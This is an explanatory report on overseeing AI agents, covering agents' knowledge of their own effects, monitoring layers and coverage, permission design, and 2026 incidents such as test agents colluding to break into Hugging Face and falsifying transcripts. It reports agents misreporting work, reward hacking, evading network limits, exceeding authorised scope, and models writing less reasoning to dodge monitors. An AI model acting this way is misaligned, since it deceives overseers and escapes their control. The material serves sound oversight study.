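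A fair test of the ordering agent would therefore compare several messages over many runs. One would say that a belt is already on its way, another that a van will make the trip anyway, and a third would say something irrelevant. The agent would have to receive each message before it acted, because it can't respond to a guarantee it doesn't know about. It still wouldn't need to learn afterwards whether the belt had arrived.

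### What agents know about what they have done

An agent can intend an effect and be wrong about whether it happened. The ordering agent might report that the factory has its new belt when it doesn't, for several reasons. It may have taken the supplier's acceptance of the order as proof of delivery, which is a false belief about an effect. It may have received a message that the order had failed and reported success anyway, which is a false report. Or it may have had no feedback channel for finding out what happened.

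Honesty would prevent only the second of these mistakes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an honest model as one whose text is "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". Such a model can still report falsehoods if its information is wrong. We can use "believe" and "know" here as *Agents of Chaos* does, to describe what an agent's behaviour and statements indicate, without claiming anything about its inner life.

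*Incident-Arena* (2026) has the clearest example of false belief. Agents had to repair a fault in a database, and in all 17 runs of the ordinary task they repaired it and correctly said so. In another 17 runs, a process they couldn't reach put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported that it had fixed the fault in 11 of those runs and that it hadn't in the other six. Before every false report, the agent had tested the database during the brief interval when it was working, so its feedback was out of date by the time it reported. The researchers built this version to test their grading system and don't present it as evidence about agents in general.

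Impossible tasks like this one can also mislead researchers. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) recommends such tasks, arguing that any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. But the 11 false reports were based on a check that did succeed. To tell a mistake from a shortcut, researchers have to look at what the agent had seen before it reported success.

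Programming agents also treat success at one stage as success at the whole task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69.3 per cent of its sample, as overstating what the agent had achieved. In 110 of these, the agent claimed that unfinished work was complete. One agent combined some changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the contribution it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The sample contains only unfaithful claims, so the percentage isn't the rate at which agents misreport their work.

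That agent probably intended to update the contribution, since it would have had no reason to upload anything if the update had already been there. It failed, and could have found that out by checking where the files had gone.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had more varied tools, including their own email accounts, files and control of a virtual computer. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished, such as deleting confidential information that in fact remained accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their cases show that such mistakes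 happen but not how often.

Comparing an agent's final report with what it wrote while working makes it easier to tell misreporting from ignorance. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) did this for 62 trials in which agents ran unwanted code hidden in their workspace. In 46 trials the agent showed at some point that it was aware of a risk, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. Three of these denied that the code had run, although independent records showed that it had. The omissions are good evidence that agents leave out things they have noticed, but the denials are harder to interpret because an agent may notice a danger and wrongly believe it has avoided it.

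Omissions also occur in routine work. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared answers to the same questions about 37 tasks, based on either the agents' reports or the full record of their actions. Answers based on the reports scored 40.7 percentage points lower. A report can leave out a failed attempt or a workaround without containing a false statement.

The ordering agent, by contrast, cannot find out whether the belt has arrived, however careful it is. It can avoid a false belief by not treating acceptance as delivery, and a false report by stating that the supplier accepted the order and that it has no news of the belt. It could learn more only from a delivery notice or a message from someone in the stores. With that feedback it could reorder a lost belt, but its aim in placing the first order would be the same.

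## What overseers can see of an AI agent's actions

The agent that ordered a conveyor belt can't find out whether it arrived, but its overseer may be able to. Someone in the factory's purchasing office could read the agent's reasoning, look up the order and check the storeroom. In oversight, an effect is observable if an overseer can learn of it in ways like these. Kalman and Garrabrant use the word differently. Kalman's sense is about working out a system's state from readings, and Garrabrant's is about what an agent can base a choice on.

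### Four layers of records

Overseers can look for evidence in an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), its tool calls, the immediate changes those calls make in a computer system, and any later effects outside that system.

| Layer | What records it | What it might show about the belt | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The developer's log of the model's reasoning | The agent wants a new belt before the old one breaks | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
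| Tool call | The software that runs the agent | The agent asked for one belt and the supplier's system accepted | Whatever happens after the reply |
| Immediate change | Server, network and account logs | The order database has a new entry | The reason for the change, and sometimes which agent made it |
| Later effect | Other people's records, if they keep any | A belt reaches the stores on Thursday | Whatever nobody outside notices or reports |

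The logs that are easiest to keep often record little of what people care about. A log may record that an agent sent a message, but not whether the recipient ignored it or paid a false invoice because of it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later effect that the company could not undo. One of its models was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the model posted them on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking submissions cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic. OpenAI could see the posting and the closing in its logs, but it relied on the contestants' citations to trace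 what happened next.

The layers also differ in what they show about intention. An agent that orders the wrong belt makes the same tool call whether it misread the part number or meant to waste money. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says it is hard to tell from actions alone whether a model is deliberately doing badly in a test or can't do better. The model's chain of thought may settle the question if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) holds that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

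Not every overseer can read a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, had no access to the chains of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore compared how often Astra and an older model, GPT-5.5, wrote that they were being tested.

Overseers can also miss what an agent is doing if they look at its tool calls one at a time. Suppose a factory's agent looks up a competitor's address, exports a price list and sends an email with an attachment. Each call may be routine, but together they give the competitor the factory's prices. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had begun monitoring the whole sequence of a long-running model's actions for this reason.

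### Coverage, delay, detection and attribution

Monitoring coverage is the share of an agent's activity that some monitor examines. A log adds to coverage only if a person reads it or a program checks it. Coverage also depends on how activity is measured. An overseer who examines 99 per cent of tool calls may still miss half of an agent's working time if the unexamined calls start long jobs.

Delay is the time between an act and when someone who could respond learns of it. The detection rate is the share of harmful acts that a monitor flags, out of the harmful acts it examines. Attribution means linking an act to the agent that performed it. If ten agents share one password, an account log can show that one of them deleted a file, but not which one.

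Much of the harm AI agents do can go unseen even when coverage and detection are both high. Suppose that agents make a million tool calls, 100 of them harmful, and that monitors examine 99 per cent of the calls and catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones they examine.

| | Harm spread evenly | Half the harm in unmonitored calls |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts in unmonitored calls | 1 | 50 |
| Harmful acts in monitored calls | 99 | 50 |
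| Harmful acts caught | 89.1 | 45 |
| Harmful acts unseen | 10.9 | 55 |

If d is the detection rate and q is the share of harm that falls outside the monitors' view, then

share unseen = 1 − (1 − q)·d

Coverage affects the result only through q, the share of harm that falls in unmonitored calls, and q can vary while coverage stays the same. If harm is spread evenly across calls, q is 1 per cent and 10.9 per cent of harm goes unseen. If half the harm falls in the unmonitored 1 per cent of calls, q is 50 per cent and 55 per cent of harm goes unseen. A perfect detector covering the same calls would reduce these figures only to 1 and 50 per cent, whereas extending the existing detector to every call would reduce both to 10 per cent.

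Harm could become concentrated in unmonitored work even if no agent seeks out such work. Overseers may leave a kind of work unmonitored because it is new or because they believe it is isolated from everything else, and they may be wrong about its risks.

A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless calls and harm is spread evenly, it raises about 9,900 false alarms along with 89 real ones. Staff who have to read more than a hundred false alarms for each real alarm may dismiss the real one too, or take days to reach it.

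### Rewarding what an evaluator can see

Overseers also train agents on the basis of what they see. People rate an agent's work, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when the raters see only part of the situation. They assume that a rater works out from what she sees how things probably stand, and rates that. She may be too generous or too harsh, so on average

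apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Training increases the apparent value. Suppose the purchasing office rates the ordering agent from its reports and never visits the stores. The agent could work in three ways, with these average values:

| Way of working | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each order and report briefly | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
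| Report success without checking | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Check each order and document every check at length | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Checking and reporting briefly is best, but it gets the lowest rating because the office can't see the checks and assumes some orders went wrong. Training would therefore favour reporting success without checking. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by increasing the office's overestimate of its work. If the office learned to recognise unsupported reports, training would favour lengthy documentation, even though the time it takes makes the work worth less. They call this overjustification.

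They prove that if the behaviour with the highest apparent value isn't truly the best, then compared with the best behaviour it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation: if one way of working looks at least as good as another but is really worse, its value must be overestimated more or underestimated less.

The argument holds even if the agent doesn't intend the rater's mistake, since training can strengthen a misleading habit just because it earns high ratings. But it depends on the rater not knowing the agent's habits. An office that knew its agent never checked would discount the agent's reports. Lang and colleagues show that allowing for the rater's limited view can sometimes recover what she values. In other cases the same ratings fit several sets of values, and more ratings of the same kind won't show which is right.

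Automated graders can also miss how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, which strengthened the behaviour. Anyone who had seen how the agent got its answer would have known it had not done the task.

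### What OpenAI did not see in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

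OpenAI had evidence of related behaviour well before the attack. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board around the end of May. On 27 June a security tool reported unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to a test whose agents were using a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led investigators to discover that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Testing resumed two days later.

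The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, after another internal alert, when the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had therefore seen the effect before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. OpenAI found the evidence about nine days after the break-in began, whereas the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines.

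Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Better detection would not have helped the staff on 27 June, who had already found the message board. But much of the agents' reasoning was in records that nobody examined in time. METR later collected about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it now knows what behaviour to look for.

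Even afterwards, investigators found it hard to establish what had happened. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to work out the times themselves. They estimated that they had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, and that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. They reconstructed how the attack developed by tracing messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them.

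The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident of being able to detect such lies.

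The two organisations also describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test favours METR's interpretation, because the agents continued the attack even though they could already produce the answers. The tool calls alone would not have distinguished between the two aims, because an agent might search the same files for answers as for information about the scorer.

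In another case the delay was longer. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents entered a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. OpenAI did not find out until August, so for at least a month it could not warn the portal's operators or check what its agents had done there.

### What OpenAI says it monitors

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that this meant models its own staff were using, such as internal coding agents, and training runs for its most advanced models. Its monitors did not cover all the work in which models used tools. The technical report published eight days later describes a narrower focus, on internal coding and not on research. On either account, OpenAI left much of its testing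 unmonitored, partly because it relied on isolating the agents being tested.

This explains how OpenAI could publish a reassuring statement on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents with the break-in. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring staff access to a long-running model several weeks earlier. The statement concerned a limited group of users whose sessions OpenAI was monitoring closely. OpenAI had also replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new monitor in place. The monitor caught considerably more than the previous safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But the model didn't necessarily repeat the misbehaviour in each replay, so the replays didn't precisely measure the detection rate.

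In August OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The technical report sets a wider goal of monitoring the chain of thought in every task where a model is connected to tools. By September OpenAI said it was monitoring all of Astra's work with tools inside the company and extending similar monitoring to customers' use of the model.

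In the August system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the tool calls and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Because the detectors use little computing, it is practical to check every token, but the investigators never see a harmful act that the detectors miss.

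OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. It expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The response may therefore take an hour from when the system flags the concern. The target doesn't limit how long the system takes to flag an act, or the delay if it never does.

These statements describe coverage of models' reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its computers and networks, which record immediate changes in its own systems. But even complete coverage of the models and these systems would not show what a customer's supplier did with an order, or who copied a file after an agent published it.

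### Less reasoning to read

While OpenAI was extending its monitoring, its newest model became harder to monitor. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can detect its misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* measured this for earlier models by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour and clears 80 per cent of innocent cases scores 0.72. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

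OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor for Astra. One read only the chain of thought, another read only the actions, and the third, which OpenAI uses in practice, read both. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths when monitors read only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when they read both. It scored higher than Sol when they read only the actions.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. A gap remained in some tests. For example, when researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, Astra's answers changed, but it often presented them in its reasoning as conclusions it had reached independently. A monitor reading that reasoning couldn't detect the opinion's influence.

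The better results for actions are partly reassuring, because Astra's final answers mentioned some influences more often than Sol's. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it hid a violation less skilfully than Sol. OpenAI also thinks that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without reasoning text, but that subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake.

A chain of thought is also less useful as evidence if the model can shape it at will. OpenAI measures this ability by instructing models to reason in a certain way, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. It calls the ability chain-of-thought controllability, which is unrelated to control in Kalman's or Garrabrant's sense. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's results for chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Astra followed the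 instructions in 60.9 per cent of these, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI also found that telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to write less.

The cause of the change is uncertain. Lang's argument suggests that models will learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning if trainers reward it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. It found that the change accompanied a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this ability had increased about tenfold, measured by how long the tasks would take a person, though the model may have seen some of the test material in training.

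Astra uses looped Transformers, which let a model do more internal processing before it writes anything. Some outside experts worry about this design, but OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

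OpenAI says that its most worrying results came mainly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But Apollo Research found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

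OpenAI says that if monitorability declines as much in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI should be less confident now. This seems right for subtle misbehaviour, since the monitor OpenAI relies on already does worse with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but did not specify the limit in that promise.

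## Matching an AI agent's permissions to what is observed

An overseer who can't see everything an AI agent does can still limit the agent's technical permissions, which let it use tools and reach resources such as a company's payment system. The less the overseer can notice and correct, the fewer permissions they have reason to grant.

A simple rule follows. An overseer should grant a permission only where it would notice harmful effects and stop them before they become impossible to undo, or where the worst possible loss is small. The first condition is an inequality:

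detection time + response time < time to irreversibility

Detection time is the delay before someone who can respond learns of the act. Response time is how long that person then takes to stop or reverse the harm. Time to irreversibility is how long after the act the harm can still be stopped or reversed.

Suppose a factory takes 5 minutes to detect an agent's mistake and another 10 to respond. The agent can have permission to delete files that the factory can recover for 30 days, because 15 minutes is soon enough to restore them. A payment that settles in 2 minutes can't be stopped in time, so a person should approve it first unless the sum is small.

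The factory needs to use times that hold even on a bad day, not averages. If nobody reads alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning, a file recoverable for 30 days still passes, but one recoverable for only a day doesn't. The 30-day period also holds only if the agent can't delete the backups. If the factory would never notice an effect, no recovery period is long enough.

To judge the worst loss, an overseer has to consider everything the agent could do before somebody intervenes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. Limiting each action may not keep this effect small. An agent that can make six payments a minute of up to £20 each can spend £1,800 in the 15 minutes before the factory stops it. A daily limit of £100 would cap the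 day's loss whether or not anyone was watching. *General controls*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends keeping a running record of an agent's actions so that many permitted steps can't add up to a forbidden one.

The rule applies to reading as well as writing. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent summarises customers' cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they are sent. Approval limits what the agent can send, but it can't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent the agent from disclosing them by another permitted route.

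### Who sees the effect

An effect may be seen by only the agent, only its overseer, both, or neither. The table gives a tool for each of these four cases, with a permission that would suit it.

| | The overseer sees the effect | The overseer doesn't see the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent sees the effect** | Editing a stock list that keeps its old versions: allow it | Running trial code on a machine whose activity nobody logs: allow it only in isolation, on copies of files |
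| **The agent doesn't see the effect** | Ordering a spare part whose delivery the storekeeper records: allow it up to a spending limit, with a supplier that accepts returns | Emailing a price list to another company: require approval for each message |

An agent that sees the effects of its actions can correct some mistakes before anyone else notices them. If it enters 500 belts in a stock list instead of 50, it may spot the error when it rereads the list. But an overseer can't rely on this, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed, and an agent that intended a harmful effect would have no reason to reverse it. Permissions should therefore depend more on what the overseer sees than on what the agent sees.

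Preventing an agent from observing an effect doesn't stop it from pursuing that effect either, so the factory would gain nothing by withholding delivery notices from the agent that orders its conveyor belts.

A tool with several effects can also belong in several cells. The storekeeper sees the belt arrive, but nobody at the factory sees the supplier infer from a series of orders that the factory is expanding. A spending limit doesn't prevent that inference, so if the expansion is secret, the factory may need someone to approve orders that would reveal it, however cheap.

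### Least privilege and least agency

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its work requires. OWASP applies this to an AI model that summarises a user's incoming email. The model should have read-only access, and only to email the user is allowed to open. It then cannot send anything, even if it makes a mistake or is manipulated by a malicious email.

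In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft suggests designing roles around small tasks, such as drafting a support ticket, rather than around teams. It warns that permissions tend to grow without anyone reconsidering them. For example, a team gives an agent read access to look for faults, later wants it to fix them too, and grants it broader access than the repairs require.

An overseer can limit an agent's autonomy as well as its access. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten security risks of AI agents, including the misuse of legitimate tools and the abuse of credentials. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's framework introduces a principle of "least agency", which is to give agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. An agent that pays any invoice it judges correct may need access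 to the same accounts as an agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release, but the second agent has less autonomy because it has to wait for the clerk.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting agency inside the model instead. They divide agency into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues its goals. They would train probes to measure these properties from the model's internal activity, then adjust that activity to bring the properties to a chosen level. Regulators could set lower levels for sensitive industries. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the proposal and say it needs empirical validation. For now, requiring a clerk to release each payment is a more dependable safeguard, because the payment system can enforce that requirement whatever is happening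 inside the model.

### Credentials and allow-lists

An agent usually reaches a resource with a credential, such as a password or a digital token. OpenAI advises companies against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials. In its arrangement, a person's request creates a task token that records who asked for the work and what it is for. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower, short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The resource then checks whether that credential covers what the agent is trying to do.

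A credential that expires after 10 minutes limits how long an agent can cause harm with it, even if nobody notices, but it doesn't reverse what the agent did in those 10 minutes. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity, so that logs record which agent acted, and adding extra permissions only for the duration of a particular job. Companies also need to practise withdrawing those permissions. If revoking a credential takes an hour, the response time in the inequality is at least an hour, however quickly somebody raises the alarm.

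An allow-list names the tools, operations and destinations that an agent may use, and software blocks everything else. OWASP says this software should sit outside the agent, because a model can misinterpret an instruction not to do something, or text in a document can cause the model to ignore it. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a "policy engine" that intercepts each action before it happens. The engine can allow the action, block it or ask the user to confirm it. It might ask the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500, and block any above $500.

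Allow-lists can change with the task. Díaz and colleagues suggest that an agent should not be able to delete files while helping with creative writing, even if it can at other times. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a version of this for agents that use websites. For each task, a separate component decides which sites are relevant. The design has one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for a recipe could read the ingredients on one site and fill a basket on another, but it couldn't open the user's unrelated accounts. Google's first release tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

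### Sandboxes, drafts and approvals

Allow-lists work less well for an agent that writes and runs its own code, since a few general commands can do almost anything. One solution is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can change only what the overseer has put there. If the sandbox contains only copies, the agent can ruin them without much loss. OWASP also suggests removing dangerous commands, limiting network access and, where possible, replacing free use of code with a small set of approved operations. Limiting network access matters most because nobody can reliably retrieve data once it has left the sandbox.

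A sandbox satisfies the rule only if it really is isolated. OpenAI warns that the software connecting a model to its tools doesn't provide isolation by itself. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had left much of its testing unmonitored, partly because it relied on isolation. An overseer should therefore watch the sandbox's boundary, even when ignoring most of what happens inside.

Another approach is to separate preparing a change from making it. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix a fault in a private program. The agent may read the code, run tests and propose a draft correction, but it can't put the correction into use. Suppose a file in the program contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may follow them and waste time, but the company's rules stop the change before it reaches customers.

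Drafts and delays increase the right-hand side of the inequality. If the factory's bank holds each payment for an hour, the same 15 minutes of detection and response is fast enough, and the factory needn't approve every payment in advance. Without the hold, detection and response would have to be more than seven times as fast to catch a payment that settles in 2 minutes. Undo functions help in the same way if they work, and Microsoft recommends testing them as carefully as any other feature.

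If a step can't be delayed or reversed, a person can approve it beforehand, so that problems can be detected before the agent acts. Parker says that Chrome's agent tries to stop for the user's permission before it completes a payment or sends a message. It also shows the user a log of its work and lets her take over at any time.

Approval is a weak safeguard when the approver doesn't understand what she is approving. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of an assistant that relies on false information in its memory and says a payment to a supplier is safe because it has met policy requirements. A finance worker then approves the payment, which is fraudulent. OWASP therefore advises that agents should not write their own requests for consent. The approver should see the important details in plain language, and the system should refuse the action if any of them later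 changes. For critical steps, OWASP recommends approval by several people in different roles.

Too many requests make approval worse. OWASP describes "approval fatigue" in people who have to approve many actions that are nearly all fine. Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and each takes a person 2 minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take more than 13 hours. If the inequality picks out only 12 whose effects nobody could undo in time, she can check those in 24 minutes.

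### What restrictions cost

All these restrictions make agents less useful, and overseers are often tempted to relax them. According to OWASP, a general-purpose agent with every permission is easier to set up than several specialised agents that each have only the permissions one kind of task requires. The specialised agents sometimes fail for lack of a permission, which annoys users and makes work for administrators. As a compromise, OWASP suggests separate agents at least for permissions that could allow severe damage, such as running commands. It also notes that users have little incentive to restrict an agent themselves, because working out what it needs takes time and a wrong guess may stop it from finishing.

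It is hard to tell from the developers' guidance how large these drawbacks are. Díaz and colleagues describe a trade-off between usefulness and security but don't measure either. Parker says that Google tests Chrome's agent on malicious websites and judges changes by how often the attacks succeed, but he doesn't give the rate. He also says that it is hard to strike the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affect users' tasks. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a customer-service agent that Google has published for handling returns. Safeguards outside the model verify its actions and restrict the code it generates, on the assumption that somebody may have manipulated the model. The example shows that developers can build such an agent, but not how often the safeguards would fail or how many honest customers they would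 turn away.

A proper comparison would give the same tasks to an agent with and without the restrictions, including some tasks that contain attacks. It would count the harmful actions the agent completed, the legitimate tasks it finished and the approvals it asked for. The count of harmful actions means little without the other two, because a system could keep it low by blocking most of the work.

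The lack of figures matters less for a fixed limit than for a judgement made by a model. If software outside the agent blocks purchases above $500, and the agent has no other way to spend money, we know without an experiment that it can't make a $5,000 purchase in one step. We still need experiments to find out how often the limit blocks a purchase the user wanted.

### Effects that nobody listed

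To apply the rule, an overseer has to estimate how long it has before an effect becomes irreversible. It can't do this for effects it hasn't thought of, and a permitted tool may have many of them.

OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can go on processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within its permissions, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may instead infer that renewing the subscription is part of its job.

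Unlisted effects can also come from combining tools that seem harmless separately. Microsoft mentions an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Sotiropoulos describes an agent permitted to delete old records and send email. An attacker misleads it into treating current records as old, so it deletes them and emails their contents outside the organisation, using only tools it was allowed to use. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* includes "unsafe chaining" among the ways agents misuse legitimate tools.

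OWASP concedes that permissions "define what is permitted, not what is wise", and that agents' new sequences of actions are hard to specify in advance. It recommends automatically withdrawing some permissions when an agent reads material from an untrusted source. The agent could continue its task but could no longer change records, read sensitive ones or send anything out. Díaz and colleagues point out that such fixed rules will sometimes be wrong. Sending an email after reading a document may leak a secret, or it may be what the user requested.

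Google therefore adds models that evaluate an agent's actions in context. In Chrome, a second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can block it. This model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so a malicious page can't influence it directly, but it also has less information to work with. Díaz and colleagues accept that such models can be fooled and are not enough on their own for irreversible actions.

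An overseer can limit damage without foreseeing every effect. If the factory lets an agent email only 12 approved addresses, it prevents whatever might have followed from emailing anyone else. A spending cap similarly limits purchases the factory never imagined. But these limits don't prevent an agent from sending the wrong thing to an approved address, or from signing a low-priced contract with expensive terms. For the invoice agent, OpenAI recommends requiring approval for any new commitment. This covers contracts that nobody had listed, but only if the system can recognise a commitment before the agent makes it.

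The objection is right that no overseer can verify the inequality for every possible effect. But neither can an employer who gives a person a permission, so this alone is not a reason to refuse one. The rule is still a good test for the effects an overseer can foresee, and caps on money, data and destinations give some protection against the rest. If an unforeseen effect could be catastrophic and no cap would contain it, the overseer has good reason to withhold the permission.

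### Permissions withdrawn in 2026

A developer sometimes discovers that its oversight was inadequate only after granting a permission. By July 2026 OpenAI had restored its staff's access to a long-running model on condition that it monitored whole sequences of the model's actions. In August it made monitoring a condition of any tool use by GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI imposed a much broader restriction in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead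 connected the pause with incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and the pause appears to still be in force as of early October. It has also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

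Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments. The pause in training lasted several weeks, but it is less clear whether the external evaluations have resumed.

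Taking tools away is a crude way to satisfy the inequality, but it is reasonable when a developer no longer trusts its estimate of the detection time. An agent without tools can still mislead whoever reads its answers, but it can't enter another organisation's computers. The developer loses the work the agent would have done with the tools, and if it halts its tests, it also learns less about what its agents would do if it gave the tools back.

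## How much of an AI agent's activity should be observable

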